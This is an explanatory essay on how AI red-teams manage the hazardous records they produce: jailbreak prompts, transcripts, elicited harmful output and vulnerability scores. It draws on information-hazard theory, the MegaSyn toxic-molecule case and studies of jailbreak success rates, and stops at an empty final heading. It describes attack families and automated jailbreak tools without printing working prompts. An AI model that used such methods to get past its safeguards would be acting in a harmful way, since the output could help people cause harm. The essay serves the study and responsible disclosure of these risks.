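# Handling the dangerous material that AI red-teaming produces

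## What red-teaming leaves behind

AI red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking or misusing an AI system to find its failures before others do. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for staff who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security later adopted it, as did makers of chatbots and image generators. A 2023 US presidential order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition leaves open who should do the testing and how to document, report and manage the findings.

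Red-teaming findings need managing because a successful attack leaves behind the words that got past the model's safeguards, the surrounding conversation, and the model's output. Developers need this material to fix the fault. It is also an information hazard, meaning its spread could cause harm, because someone who intends to use the forbidden output can get it with the same words.

Many kinds of people do the testing. Microsoft has had a dedicated AI red team since 2018, and by October 2024 the team had covered more than 100 products in over 80 operations, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Other developers bring in outside experts on national security or medicine, hire crowdworkers by the hour, or let attendees test a model at a live event, as happened at the hacker convention DEF CON. Academics, specialist firms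 such as Gray Swan, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run exercises, and bounty hunters take part for prize money. Testing is increasingly automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. The same researchers then ran 22,500 automated attacks for one experiment. By comparison, the AI company Anthropic's public dataset of attacks by crowdworkers holds 38,961.

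Much of this work is a search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. A jailbreak may be a single message or a template that anyone can reuse with a new request. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as methods that need heavy computation and full access to the model, and that handmade jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more widely than machine-computed ones. Some red-teaming doesn't involve jailbreaks. For example, Microsoft's team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

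### The kinds of record

A red-team record is any product of this work. The most obvious example is the attack prompt, the text of the jailbreak. The developer's engineers need it to confirm the fault and to check that later changes have not brought it back (a regression test). Other researchers need it to reproduce the claim, but a stranger who obtains it can also paste it into the model and use it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that builds shared AI tests, prohibits publishing exact prompts and reusable templates. Even the developer of the failing system gets only a description of the general failure mechanism, because a developer who has the benchmark's prompts may tune the model to pass them without making it more resistant to other attacks. Authorised auditors get the full material under controlled conditions.

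Attack code writes such prompts automatically. Red teams want it because testing by hand cannot keep pace with the number of products, and Microsoft publishes its own framework, PyRIT, as open source. Attackers want it because it can still write new prompts after a patch blocks an old one. Researchers disagree about whether to publish it. *JailBound* (2026), a study of jailbreak testing, released its code and aggregate results but withheld the generated prompts, the attack records and the model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters). The MLCommons rule lists automation code among the things to withhold. This stricter rule seems more consistent when the code works as intended, because a capable reader could use the code to generate new prompts. Withholding only the old prompts mostly stops readers who cannot run the program.

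A transcript records the full exchange between a tester and a model. It lets an auditor see that the failure happened and under what conditions, which a success rate alone does not, and it shows defenders where the model failed. An attacker can learn the same things from it, including from the failed attempts. Microsoft's team breaks each attack into components, one of which, the "procedure", lists the steps required to reproduce the attack. Automated systems accumulate such knowledge by design. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes a program that stores what worked in past attacks. In its ethics note, the paper classifies the prompts, logs and memory records as sensitive because they may contain strategies that work again, and recommends that developers use the most reliable entries in regression tests.

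Elicited content, the harmful material that the model produced under attack, is the hardest kind to judge. People who train safety filters or score attacks need examples of it. Some of it is merely unpleasant, but some, such as child sexual abuse material, is illegal to possess in most countries. Technical instructions can be anything from nonsense to a working method, and the holder often cannot tell. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, labelled 1,040 model responses by hand. For weapons and hacking requests, they counted a response as a success if it gave steps, whether or not the steps would work. They also found that annotators struggle to check claims outside their own knowledge. The label "successful attack" is therefore little guide to how dangerous a file's contents are, and finding out would take an expert, who would then also have the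 contents.

Reading the material can also harm the people who do it. The annotation work for *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of how models represent dangerous concepts internally, exposed two workers to requests involving violence, self-harm, sexual exploitation and hate. The researchers published only aggregate results from that work, and they keep the prompts, annotations and full harmful completions under controlled access.

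Test questions can be hazardous before any model has answered them, because a reader can learn from a precise question what is worth asking. Evaluators need a fixed set of questions to compare models, and they need to keep it private or developers will train on it. In the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, the instructions ranged from a broad heading such as physical harm to making one named poison, and both extremes led to more successful attacks than the middle level did. The researchers argue that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without seeing the instructions behind them. In the work they reviewed, some teams had published their instructions in full, others had withheld them to prevent misuse, and others had never described them.

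Red-teaming also produces scores that show which models fail most often. Customers and regulators want this information, but so does anyone choosing a model to misuse. It stays useful longest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the maker cannot recall or patch every copy. But the scores are less reliable than they look. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same responses from two Meta models under the same attack. One judge put the attack's success rate at 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer, a difference that was not significant after statistical correction. Another put the rates at 3.5% and 7.7%, a difference that remained significant. Hand labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, which is no real difference. A published ranking can therefore lead attackers to choose, and customers to avoid, a model that is no weaker than one ranked as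 safer.

Some findings affect outside parties who did not ask for a test. A model under evaluation may find a real flaw in someone else's software or cryptography. If the provider does not know about it, the flaw is a zero-day vulnerability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains in its glossary that the term refers to the zero days the provider has had to patch the flaw before someone can exploit it. The red team has the details but cannot fix the flaw itself. The provider needs those details at once, and criminals and intelligence services would also like to have them.

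### One finding and its copies

These records multiply quickly. Suppose Ana, a contractor testing a chatbot for its developer, writes a template that makes the chatbot give detailed help with a dangerous chemical. By the time she closes the window, there are copies of the exchange in her own notes, on her employer's testing platform and in the developer's server logs, and she controls only the copy in her notes.

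The tester files a bug report and pastes in the template and the whole reply, since the engineers will want to see both. The developer controls the report, but everyone assigned to the case can read it, and another company may own the software that stores it. An engineer writes a dozen variants of the template for the regression tests. Two weeks later the chatbot refuses them all, and the developer considers the matter closed.

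Some months later, with the developer's consent, Ana and two university colleagues write a paper. The public version describes the weakness and gives one shortened example, while the reviewers also get an appendix with the full text. Once the paper is posted, the three of them can correct it but cannot take it back from anyone who has saved it.

A reviewer asks how others can reproduce the result, so the team uploads a dataset of 400 prompts with the model's replies. There is precedent for this in JailbreakBench, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes. It keeps a public repository of prompts, responses and verdicts, along with each attack's settings and the number of queries it took, and a user can load an entry with one line of code. The repository already includes strings from earlier attack methods and from JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks.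 A host can take such a page down, but it can't remove the copies people have downloaded. Red-teaming research also relies heavily on old material. Wan and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 papers they reviewed reused an existing taxonomy of risks. For their own tests, they used all 520 requests from AdvBench, a 2023 dataset that was the most reused in their sample. The team's 400 prompts turn up in two larger collections, one of which has dropped the content warning.

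Finally, a company that has never heard of Ana adds one of those collections to its training data to teach a new model to refuse. *JailbreakBench* defended open release on this ground, while acknowledging that researchers had hesitated to publish such material because it could be misused. *DANGERLENS* lists among the principal dangers using hazardous prompts and completions to update a model for harmful ends, so someone else could use the same collection to undo the defence it helped build.

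At this point Ana can delete her notes, and the developer can delete its report. Neither can delete the training set, and nobody has a list of who holds copies of it.

### An early case from drug discovery

A small drug company faced the same problem before the release of ChatGPT. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, of Raleigh, North Carolina, used software called MegaSyn to design candidate medicines for rare diseases. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked the company to speak about how such tools might go wrong. Sean Ekins, its chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had never thought about the question. To prepare, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. They were red-teaming their own system, though they did not use the term.

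Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac and returned about 40,000 molecules. They included known chemical weapons and many new substances, a good number of which the software rated as more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Nobody made or tested any of them. Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed a line, and they decided against further computation to narrow the list, which would have produced a more dangerous record than the raw output. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right, because once they could demonstrate the threat, they had a duty to take it no further.

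They considered deleting everything. They told Radiolab's *Bad Ideas* (2023) that they decided against silence because other people could do the same with public data and might have done so already. So they gave the talk, and in March 2022 Urbina, Ekins and colleagues published a short comment, "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The comment described the kind of exercise they had run and how easy it had been. According to the summary in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), it also recommended, among other things, that developers let the public use such models through a controlled interface, with code and data available only on request, and that there be a hotline for reporting misuse.

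They did not release the list itself. Urbina encrypted it on a computer with no internet connection. When staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council asked for the data during a video call, Ekins refused, as he did when other scientists asked. He worried that chemists would work out which molecules were easiest to make, and make them.

Opinions differ on how much this protected anyone. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, credits the team with publishing a warning and withholding operational detail. Ekins was harder on himself, telling Radiolab it was "bad enough" to have published an article that tells people how to do it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, found the comment a little too alarmist. She saw the list as one of ingredients, far from a usable weapon, and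 thought new controls were premature until someone showed that the technology could readily lead to one. Elana Fertig, of Johns Hopkins University, replied that the speed of the search could still make a weapon quicker to develop. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that the list was worth guarding even if it was only modestly useful to a weapon-maker. Chemists have since begun to ask whether the underlying data also need guarding, which is the subject of *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*.

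### What the holder has to decide

Ekins and Urbina had no rules to follow, and AI red teams had little more guidance. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, most of them run by companies, and found no standard for disclosure. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in three cases, and released the full set of attacks in only one of those. They withheld the specifics when the subject was national security. Feffer and colleagues proposed a checklist on which teams would state who will have access to the reports, when and why, and justify withholding or delaying any detail.

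Whoever holds a red-teaming record has to decide whom to tell, and the person who can fix the flaw is often not the one who paid for the test. What to cut from the record depends on the reader. An engineer at the affected company may need the working prompt, but readers of a conference paper can usually follow the argument without it. A public release cannot be reversed, which is a reason to ask first whether sharing the material with a few named people would be enough.

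Whoever holds the material also has to decide whether to keep it. Destroying it removes the danger of a leak but also the evidence that the failure occurred, so the MLCommons rules call for securely preserving test settings, outputs, scoring records and the attack materials themselves. When Radiolab told the story, Urbina was still keeping his list on his computer in case somebody else recreated the molecules and started to make them.

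## What makes a red-team record an information hazard

Ekins and Urbina announced that drug-discovery software could find toxic molecules, and kept the list of molecules to themselves. Both the announcement and the list carried some risk, but of different kinds, and Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) had already provided terms for the difference. Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. His examples range from weapon designs to spoiled football results. He did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of knowing, and he thought that in many cases the best response to a hazard was to do nothing. Calling a red-team record an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to release it.

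### How the danger travels

Bostrom sorted hazards partly by the form in which information passes between people. A *data hazard* lies in specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Urbina's list, a working attack prompt, and a model's answer that gives a correct procedure are all data hazards. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework that would treat certain biological data like sensitive health records, because nobody can take such data back once it is on the open web.

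An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without detailed instructions. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all a well-prepared weapons developer needs. In red-teaming, the equivalent is a sentence in a paper's abstract that describes a new class of attack. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biology, pointed out that biosecurity researchers probably outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated or more creative, so they are likely to have more ideas. This argument applies less well to jailbreaks, because hobbyists on online forums produce so many of their own, than to the experts whom AI developers hire to think up questions about weapons.

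An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to facts or methods that are already public. A person who wants to do harm does not know which of many methods would work, so a defender's published list of the worst weaknesses is a useful place to start. Score tables and many test questions are attention hazards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) classifies its main result as one too. It found that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level with help from language models. The study published aggregate results without operational detail, on the ground that biosecurity specialists needed the warning early.

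Bostrom uses *template hazard* to mean harm through imitation, as when a firm copies a rival's way of working or a young person copies a bad role model. The name is misleading in red-teaming, because a reusable jailbreak template is a data hazard in his scheme. A long transcript is closer to a template hazard, since a reader can learn a skilled tester's working habits from it without reusing any of the prompts.

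A *signalling hazard* comes from what a communication reveals about its sender, including through what it omits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body, recommends that reports name the models tested unless the results show an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. A reader who knows this rule can take a missing name as a sign of such a weakness, and can often guess the model from the company that published the report. Developers could avoid this by leaving names out of reassuring reports too, but then nobody could compare models.

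Redaction may remove one of these hazards and leave another. In an experiment by Feffer and colleagues, one model produced a detailed account of how to make a named poison. The researchers printed only enough of it to show that it contained technical detail, stopping before the operative steps. They share the full set of attacks and replies only with researchers and developers' safety teams who ask for it. Readers of the paper still learn that an open-weight model gave such an answer. The researchers also acknowledged that the attack method was already public, so any uplift from the paper came from its general finding about how to write instructions.

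### What biosecurity writers added

Biological controls were developed mainly for physical materials such as pathogens and toxins. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued that information was becoming the greater concern and that existing controls were poorly suited to it. They rejected the usual single scale from openness to secrecy because the danger of a fact depends on who might use it. A rogue state may have the money, equipment and unwritten laboratory skill to act on information that a lone terrorist could not use.

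The risk of sharing a fact also depends on how many people might misuse it and how skilled they are. A few sophisticated misusers probably already know a fact that is easy to discover, so sharing it mostly helps everyone else. If the potential misusers are many and unskilled, though, most of them may be unable to find the same fact on their own. Almost anyone can paste in a jailbreak, but far fewer people could act on a correct weapons procedure, so a transcript that contains both may need a separate judgement for each.

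Lewis and colleagues support the idea of attention hazards with two brief historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful, and developed its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin a programme. Neither example shows that silence would have been better, since a public treaty can restrain some countries while giving ideas to others.

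Secrecy can also draw attention, especially when it is imposed late. A public quarrel over whether to release a finding advertises it and shows would-be attackers what experts fear. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues therefore want researchers to anticipate hazards before they start work. A red team should find this easier than most biologists do, because it sets out to produce dangerous material.

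Secrecy can also get in the way of defence. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and with the journal's agreement they withheld its genetic sequence. This left few groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Similarly, if only the person who reports a jailbreak has the model's reply, nobody else can check whether the reply is nonsense.

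The general advice is to release information in whatever way most favours defenders over attackers. That may mean checking who gets access, or publishing a result without pointing out how to misuse it.

### Hard cases

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and jailbroken models often get things wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without having to judge weapons instructions. They made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway and compared the accuracy with that of the unrestricted model. The "tax" is the share of accuracy lost:

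tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the proportion of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, so a fall from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. Jailbroken accuracy excludes refusals, so the tax measures how good the answers are separately from how often an attack gets one. One attack had a tax of up to 92% in mathematics and another had a very small one, and attacks with very different taxes often got past refusals equally well. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

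A wrong recipe is not strictly an information hazard, because it is false, though it may injure whoever tries it. The record that contains it usually is one, because it shows that the prompt got past the safeguards, and the next person to use that prompt may get a better answer. The holder may also not know that the recipe is wrong, and automatic labels are of limited help. In tests by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 replies from one model that the human annotator had not counted as harmful, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, uses four levels to separate general explanations from partial or complete procedures. Its software looks for signs such as quantities, equipment and ordered steps. The paper calls the levels proxies, and a well-organised answer that is wrong throughout could presumably score high.

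The exact wording of a jailbreak can be hazardous even when the general strategy is already widely known. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over long conversations, used strategies that earlier papers had described. It named them but withheld the exact wording, which could have helped attackers. Its author also notified none of the affected companies, because the vulnerability was not new. But if the wording is worth hiding from attackers, it is probably worth sending to the companies' engineers, who could use it in their regression tests.

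A patch lowers the hazard of an old jailbreak only on models that have received it. The same prompt may still work on another company's model or on an open-weight copy that nobody has updated. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* lists transferability and patchability among the things to consider before a release.

A statement that a named model readily helps with weapons can be an attention hazard even if it contains no method, because it saves an attacker from having to try every model. How much effort it saves is uncertain, but MLCommons took the risk seriously enough to give each of eight open-weight models only an overall grade, without revealing which model failed on which hazard. For indiscriminate weapons, the consortium expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models, because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and a lack of specialist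 knowledge is what holds attackers back. For child sexual exploitation, it intends to publish results for individual models once it can attach margins of error, because child-safety experts advised that organisations responding to such abuse could use those results.

In another recent example, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, but the announcement still revealed that the weaknesses exist, that they do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, and that they are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on one branch of the field. The last two facts are reassuring, but they also narrow an attacker's search. The companies had a good reason to accept that risk, because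 people who run other systems need to know that they should switch to the new standards soon.

Warnings without details can also do harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings about the flaws had rattled markets. Bostrom suggests that when the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more, but here that would also inform attackers.

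Records that are harmless one by one may become dangerous together. Lewis and colleagues compare them to pieces of a puzzle. A piece matters less while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find matters most. Suppose a harmful project requires five facts, four of which are in textbooks. A transcript that supplies the missing fact is more dangerous than one that repeats the other four at length, even if the repetition looks more alarming. A reviewer who checks a dataset entry by entry can easily miss this kind of danger.

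The way a collection is organised also affects how dangerous it is. Bostrom describes an *information-burying hazard*, in which irrelevant material makes useful information harder to find. With dangerous records, the same effect can protect the public. Ten thousand unsorted attempts, most of them failures, may help an attacker less than twenty labelled as successful, unless the attacker can test them all automatically. Labelling a dataset therefore makes it easier to misuse as well as more useful to other researchers.

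### Problems that look similar

Some material is illegal regardless of what a reader could learn from it. Child sexual abuse material gives its reader no new ability, but possessing it is a crime in most countries, so a team has a legal problem as soon as it holds any, even if nobody else could ever see it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* identifies child sexual exploitation as the only category whose content has no lawful purpose.

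Other material distresses its readers. Bostrom counts this as an information hazard under *evocation hazards*, in which a vivid presentation triggers harmful states of mind. Red teams should treat distress separately from the risk of misuse because the remedies differ. Wan and colleagues released their model replies with a content warning, which helps readers who would rather not look but doesn't stop readers who want the instructions. A table of laboratory conditions may also be dangerous without upsetting anyone. Automating the attacks doesn't spare people the distress, because those who review the output face similar exposure to those who attack by hand, as Feffer and colleagues note.

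A software vulnerability is a flaw that exists in a system whether or not anyone knows about it, as Anthropic and OpenAI said of the cryptographic weaknesses. The information hazard is knowledge of the flaw, which continues to circulate after a patch is released and can still endanger anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Some red-team records don't describe a particular flaw. A benchmark, for example, publicly compares systems, and a developer cannot change its ranking by issuing a patch.

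Finally, test questions may leak into training data, after which a model's score no longer measures what it should. This contamination would also spoil a test of school arithmetic, so it doesn't mean the questions are dangerous. But it is often another reason to withhold them, and MLCommons withholds its attacks because of both misuse and contamination. Contamination is easier to fix, because evaluators can write new questions and then publish any old ones that are harmless.

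### Objections to the label

Critics complain that the term covers too much. *Infohazard is a predominantly conflict theoretic concept*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes through 33 types in Bostrom's catalogue and finds that 21 involve, or may involve, people whose interests conflict. The essay also sets out a standard result in decision theory: a rational person cannot expect to lose by learning a fact before making a choice. If *u* is the value of the outcome, *a* the action and *m* the fact, then

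E[maxₐ E(u | a, m)] ≥ maxₐ E(u | a)

Someone who learns a fact before making a choice can expect to do at least as well as they would without it, because they could ignore the fact and do what they would have done anyway. So when information does harm, it mostly harms someone other than the person who learns it. One commenter pointed out that we already have a word for such information, "secret", and *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* makes a similar complaint. Knowing a cheap way to build nuclear weapons from household materials might even benefit the person who knew it, but everyone else would prefer that nobody did.

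*What are information hazards*, an explanatory essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats harm to the knower as only one part of Bostrom's concept. That part matters less for red-teaming, which exists because people's interests conflict. The essay suggests the weaker label "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and warns against applying the full label to all of biological research. By that standard, anyone who calls a transcript an information hazard should be able to describe who might misuse it and how, even if only to a trusted reviewer.

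The objection that outsiders cannot check decisions to withhold information is harder to answer. As the LessWrong essay argues, people who withhold information also withhold the evidence that others would need to judge the decision. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the methods and results of these evaluations were often very opaque, and suggested that concern about information hazards was not the only reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) noted that one developer planned to inform governments about dangerous capabilities but kept discretion over the content, and had not committed to publishing its evaluation reports. Some of the secrecy has other causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons may break national security laws or treaties, so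 they often test similar but harmless tasks instead.

There are partial remedies. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to explain how they balance openness against misuse, and mentions cryptographic commitments as one way to support trust. To make such a commitment, a team publishes a short digital fingerprint of a file, and an auditor who later sees the file can confirm that nobody has changed it. The fingerprint cannot show that the contents were dangerous, so someone still has to read them. MLCommons has let a member organisation review its attacks, although a member is not fully independent.

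*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares ways of publishing what an outside reviewer finds at an AI company. Publishing nothing protects sensitive details best but gives the public no accountability. A standard rating would convey something about the findings and might take less work to clear for release than a full report. Independent checks are still rare in research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its central claim, though the sample was small and only one person coded it. Navaie's proposals include a formal procedure for deciding disputed claims about information hazards.

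Developers can also use the label to hide embarrassments or commercial secrets, and Bostrom's broad terminology makes this easier. His catalogue includes *embarrassment hazards* and *intellectual property hazards*, so a company that hides a poor safety score to protect its reputation is managing an information hazard in his sense. Bostrom warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests. The Frontier Model Forum lists proprietary concerns beside misuse among its reasons for keeping training data private. It also accepts that researchers may publish less when a model has crossed a danger threshold, which is when the public would most like to know more. That may be justified, since such a result could well be the most useful to an attacker. But according to the same guidance, some experts think developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous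 ability. This seems right, because evidence of inability gives an attacker less to work with and other people may rely on the claim.

Holders could make the label easier to trust by giving a separate reason for each thing they leave out. MLCommons partly does this, citing the risk of misuse for its limits on weapons results and admitting that its measurements are not yet accurate enough to publish the other missing results. A company could likewise give the reason for each redaction, including when that reason is commercial.

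## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

A company that gives misuse as its reason for a redaction is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The record raises what an attacker can do.
2. The attacker could not easily get the same thing elsewhere.
3. Publication helps attackers more than it helps defenders.
4. Nobody can undo publication.

Withholding the record achieves little if it adds nothing to an attacker's abilities or the attacker already has it, and does harm if defenders would gain more from it than attackers would. The permanence of publication matters most when the holder is unsure whether any of these conditions holds.

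### A rough sum

A holder can turn the argument into a simple estimate:

added harm = attackers reached × rise in each one's chance of success × harm done by a success

The rise in an attacker's chance of success is the chance with the publication minus the chance without it. It is zero for an attacker who would have found the same prompt on a forum, and for one who could not use it. Whoever holds the material then compares the added harm with the harm that defenders prevent because of the publication. A fix doesn't count as a benefit of publishing if a private email to the developer would have produced the same fix.

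Suppose a paper includes a role-play prompt that the chatbot's developer has already patched, and 10,000 people who want help with fraud see it. Because of the patch and the other prompts freely available, seeing it raises each person's chance of pulling off a fraud by only one in a thousand. At $2,000 a fraud, the added harm is 10,000 × 0.001 × $2,000, or $20,000. Other developers also read the paper and fix the same weakness in their own chatbots. If 50,000 would-be fraudsters use those chatbots, and the fix lowers each one's chance by two in a thousand, it prevents $200,000 of fraud. Perhaps a private message to the same developers would have prevented three quarters of that. The remaining $50,000 still exceeds the harm, but by $30,000 rather than $180,000.

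Suppose someone publishes a correct protocol for making a weapon, and only 20 readers have both the wish and the laboratory skill to use it. If the protocol raises each of these readers' chance of success by one in 2,000, and a success kills 5,000 people, publication adds 20 × 0.0005 × 5,000, or 50, expected deaths. Publication might also help defenders a little, for instance by alerting suppliers to suspicious orders. If that lowers each reader's chance by one in 20,000, it averts five expected deaths, but someone could have told the suppliers privately.

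All these numbers are invented, and better ones are hard to get. Nobody can reliably distinguish a rise of one in 2,000 from a rise of one in 20,000, yet the smaller figure would make the harm and benefit of publishing equal in the weapons example. A tenfold error could also reverse the answer for the role-play prompt, but the net loss would be $150,000. The estimate is most useful for showing which number people disagree about.

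### How much an attacker gains

A jailbreak helps an attacker only if it still works and produces useful answers. Some early prompts lasted for months. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 online sources and found 803 user accounts creating and sharing them. Some prompts succeeded in 95% of attempts on the ChatGPT models of the time, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

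Old prompts do worse against newer models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, tested 11 published methods on 12 models in order of release date and found that the methods succeeded less often on the newer ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared four families of attack. Pre-written templates almost never worked on either model. The other three families, which adapt to the model or try to persuade it, accounted for 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 97% of those of Fable 5. But a newer model isn't always harder to break. One-shot persuasion, with no feedback from the model, worked in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

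Published attack methods may stay useful for longer than published prompts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that automatically rebuilds attacks from the papers that introduced them. Of the 30 attacks it rebuilt, 13 succeeded at least 70% of the time on six or more of ten models. This weakens the case for publishing a full description of a method while withholding the code, since a program can now write the code from the description. However, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers, and suggests that the models in those papers may have been easier to break.

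Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models. One type of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when scored by keyword search and 2.7% when scored by a stricter automated judge. Anyone using a published success rate to estimate an attacker's gain could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 30.

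The quality of a jailbroken model's answers matters more as models improve. The jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues measured suggested that attackers who get past the safeguards might receive poor answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking deployed safeguards. They applied each jailbreak to five sets of multiple-choice science questions, tried ten ways of asking, and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

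Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.7% on average, and only 2% under the strongest attack. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on every benchmark than the earlier Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse when they argue that it is safe.

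Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, so the best current ones may lose even less. But multiple-choice questions seem easier to answer under attack than longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. Someone who gets a correct answer about biology also still has to do all the laboratory work. And as Nikolić and colleagues point out, it is often unclear whether an internet search would have helped just as much.

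The age of a jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the answer stored with it is, because people can still use a correct protocol even if the prompt stopped working a year ago.

### Where attackers get their methods

Developers' reports on misuse offer some evidence of what real attackers use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described attempts to jailbreak Google's Gemini model as basic and reliant on publicly available prompts. According to Computer Weekly, the group had seen only a handful of such cases. In one, hackers of the kind that usually work for a state pasted in public prompts along with simple coding requests. Gemini answered one request and refused the next.

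Both sides of the publication debate can cite this case. The hackers copied published prompts, but gained very little from them and had many others to choose from.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) found that the underground market for illicit AI tools had matured, making it easier for unskilled people to get started. In February 2026, Google described services that claim to run their own models but rely on jailbroken commercial ones. Only the seller of such a service needs to see a jailbreak, so a single published prompt could serve all the seller's customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that some state-linked groups were doing their own work, inventing expert personas and scenarios and using specialised security datasets.

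Attackers may also bring expertise. In an extortion case that Anthropic described in August 2025, the criminal gave the company's coding agent a file of preferred methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop concluded from it that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO reported Anthropic's view that individuals could now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. If so, a published method may now reach more people who can use it. Anthropic's 2026 report also includes snippets of attackers' prompts and code, so the company evidently thought that defenders would gain more from them than attackers would.

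These reports are weak evidence of how much attackers depend on publications. Developers see only the misuse they catch on their own services, not what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer. A prompt copied from a paper also looks the same in a log as one copied from a forum. Some attackers may not need a jailbreak. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses to each unaltered request, and the success rate was 50% under the stricter judge.

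Publication matters most to people between novice and expert. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the publication contains. A new scientific insight may help highly skilled attackers who had not quite reached it. Code mainly helps less skilled people, because experts could have written it from the paper. A prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot helps even people with almost no skill.

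### How fast attackers use what they read

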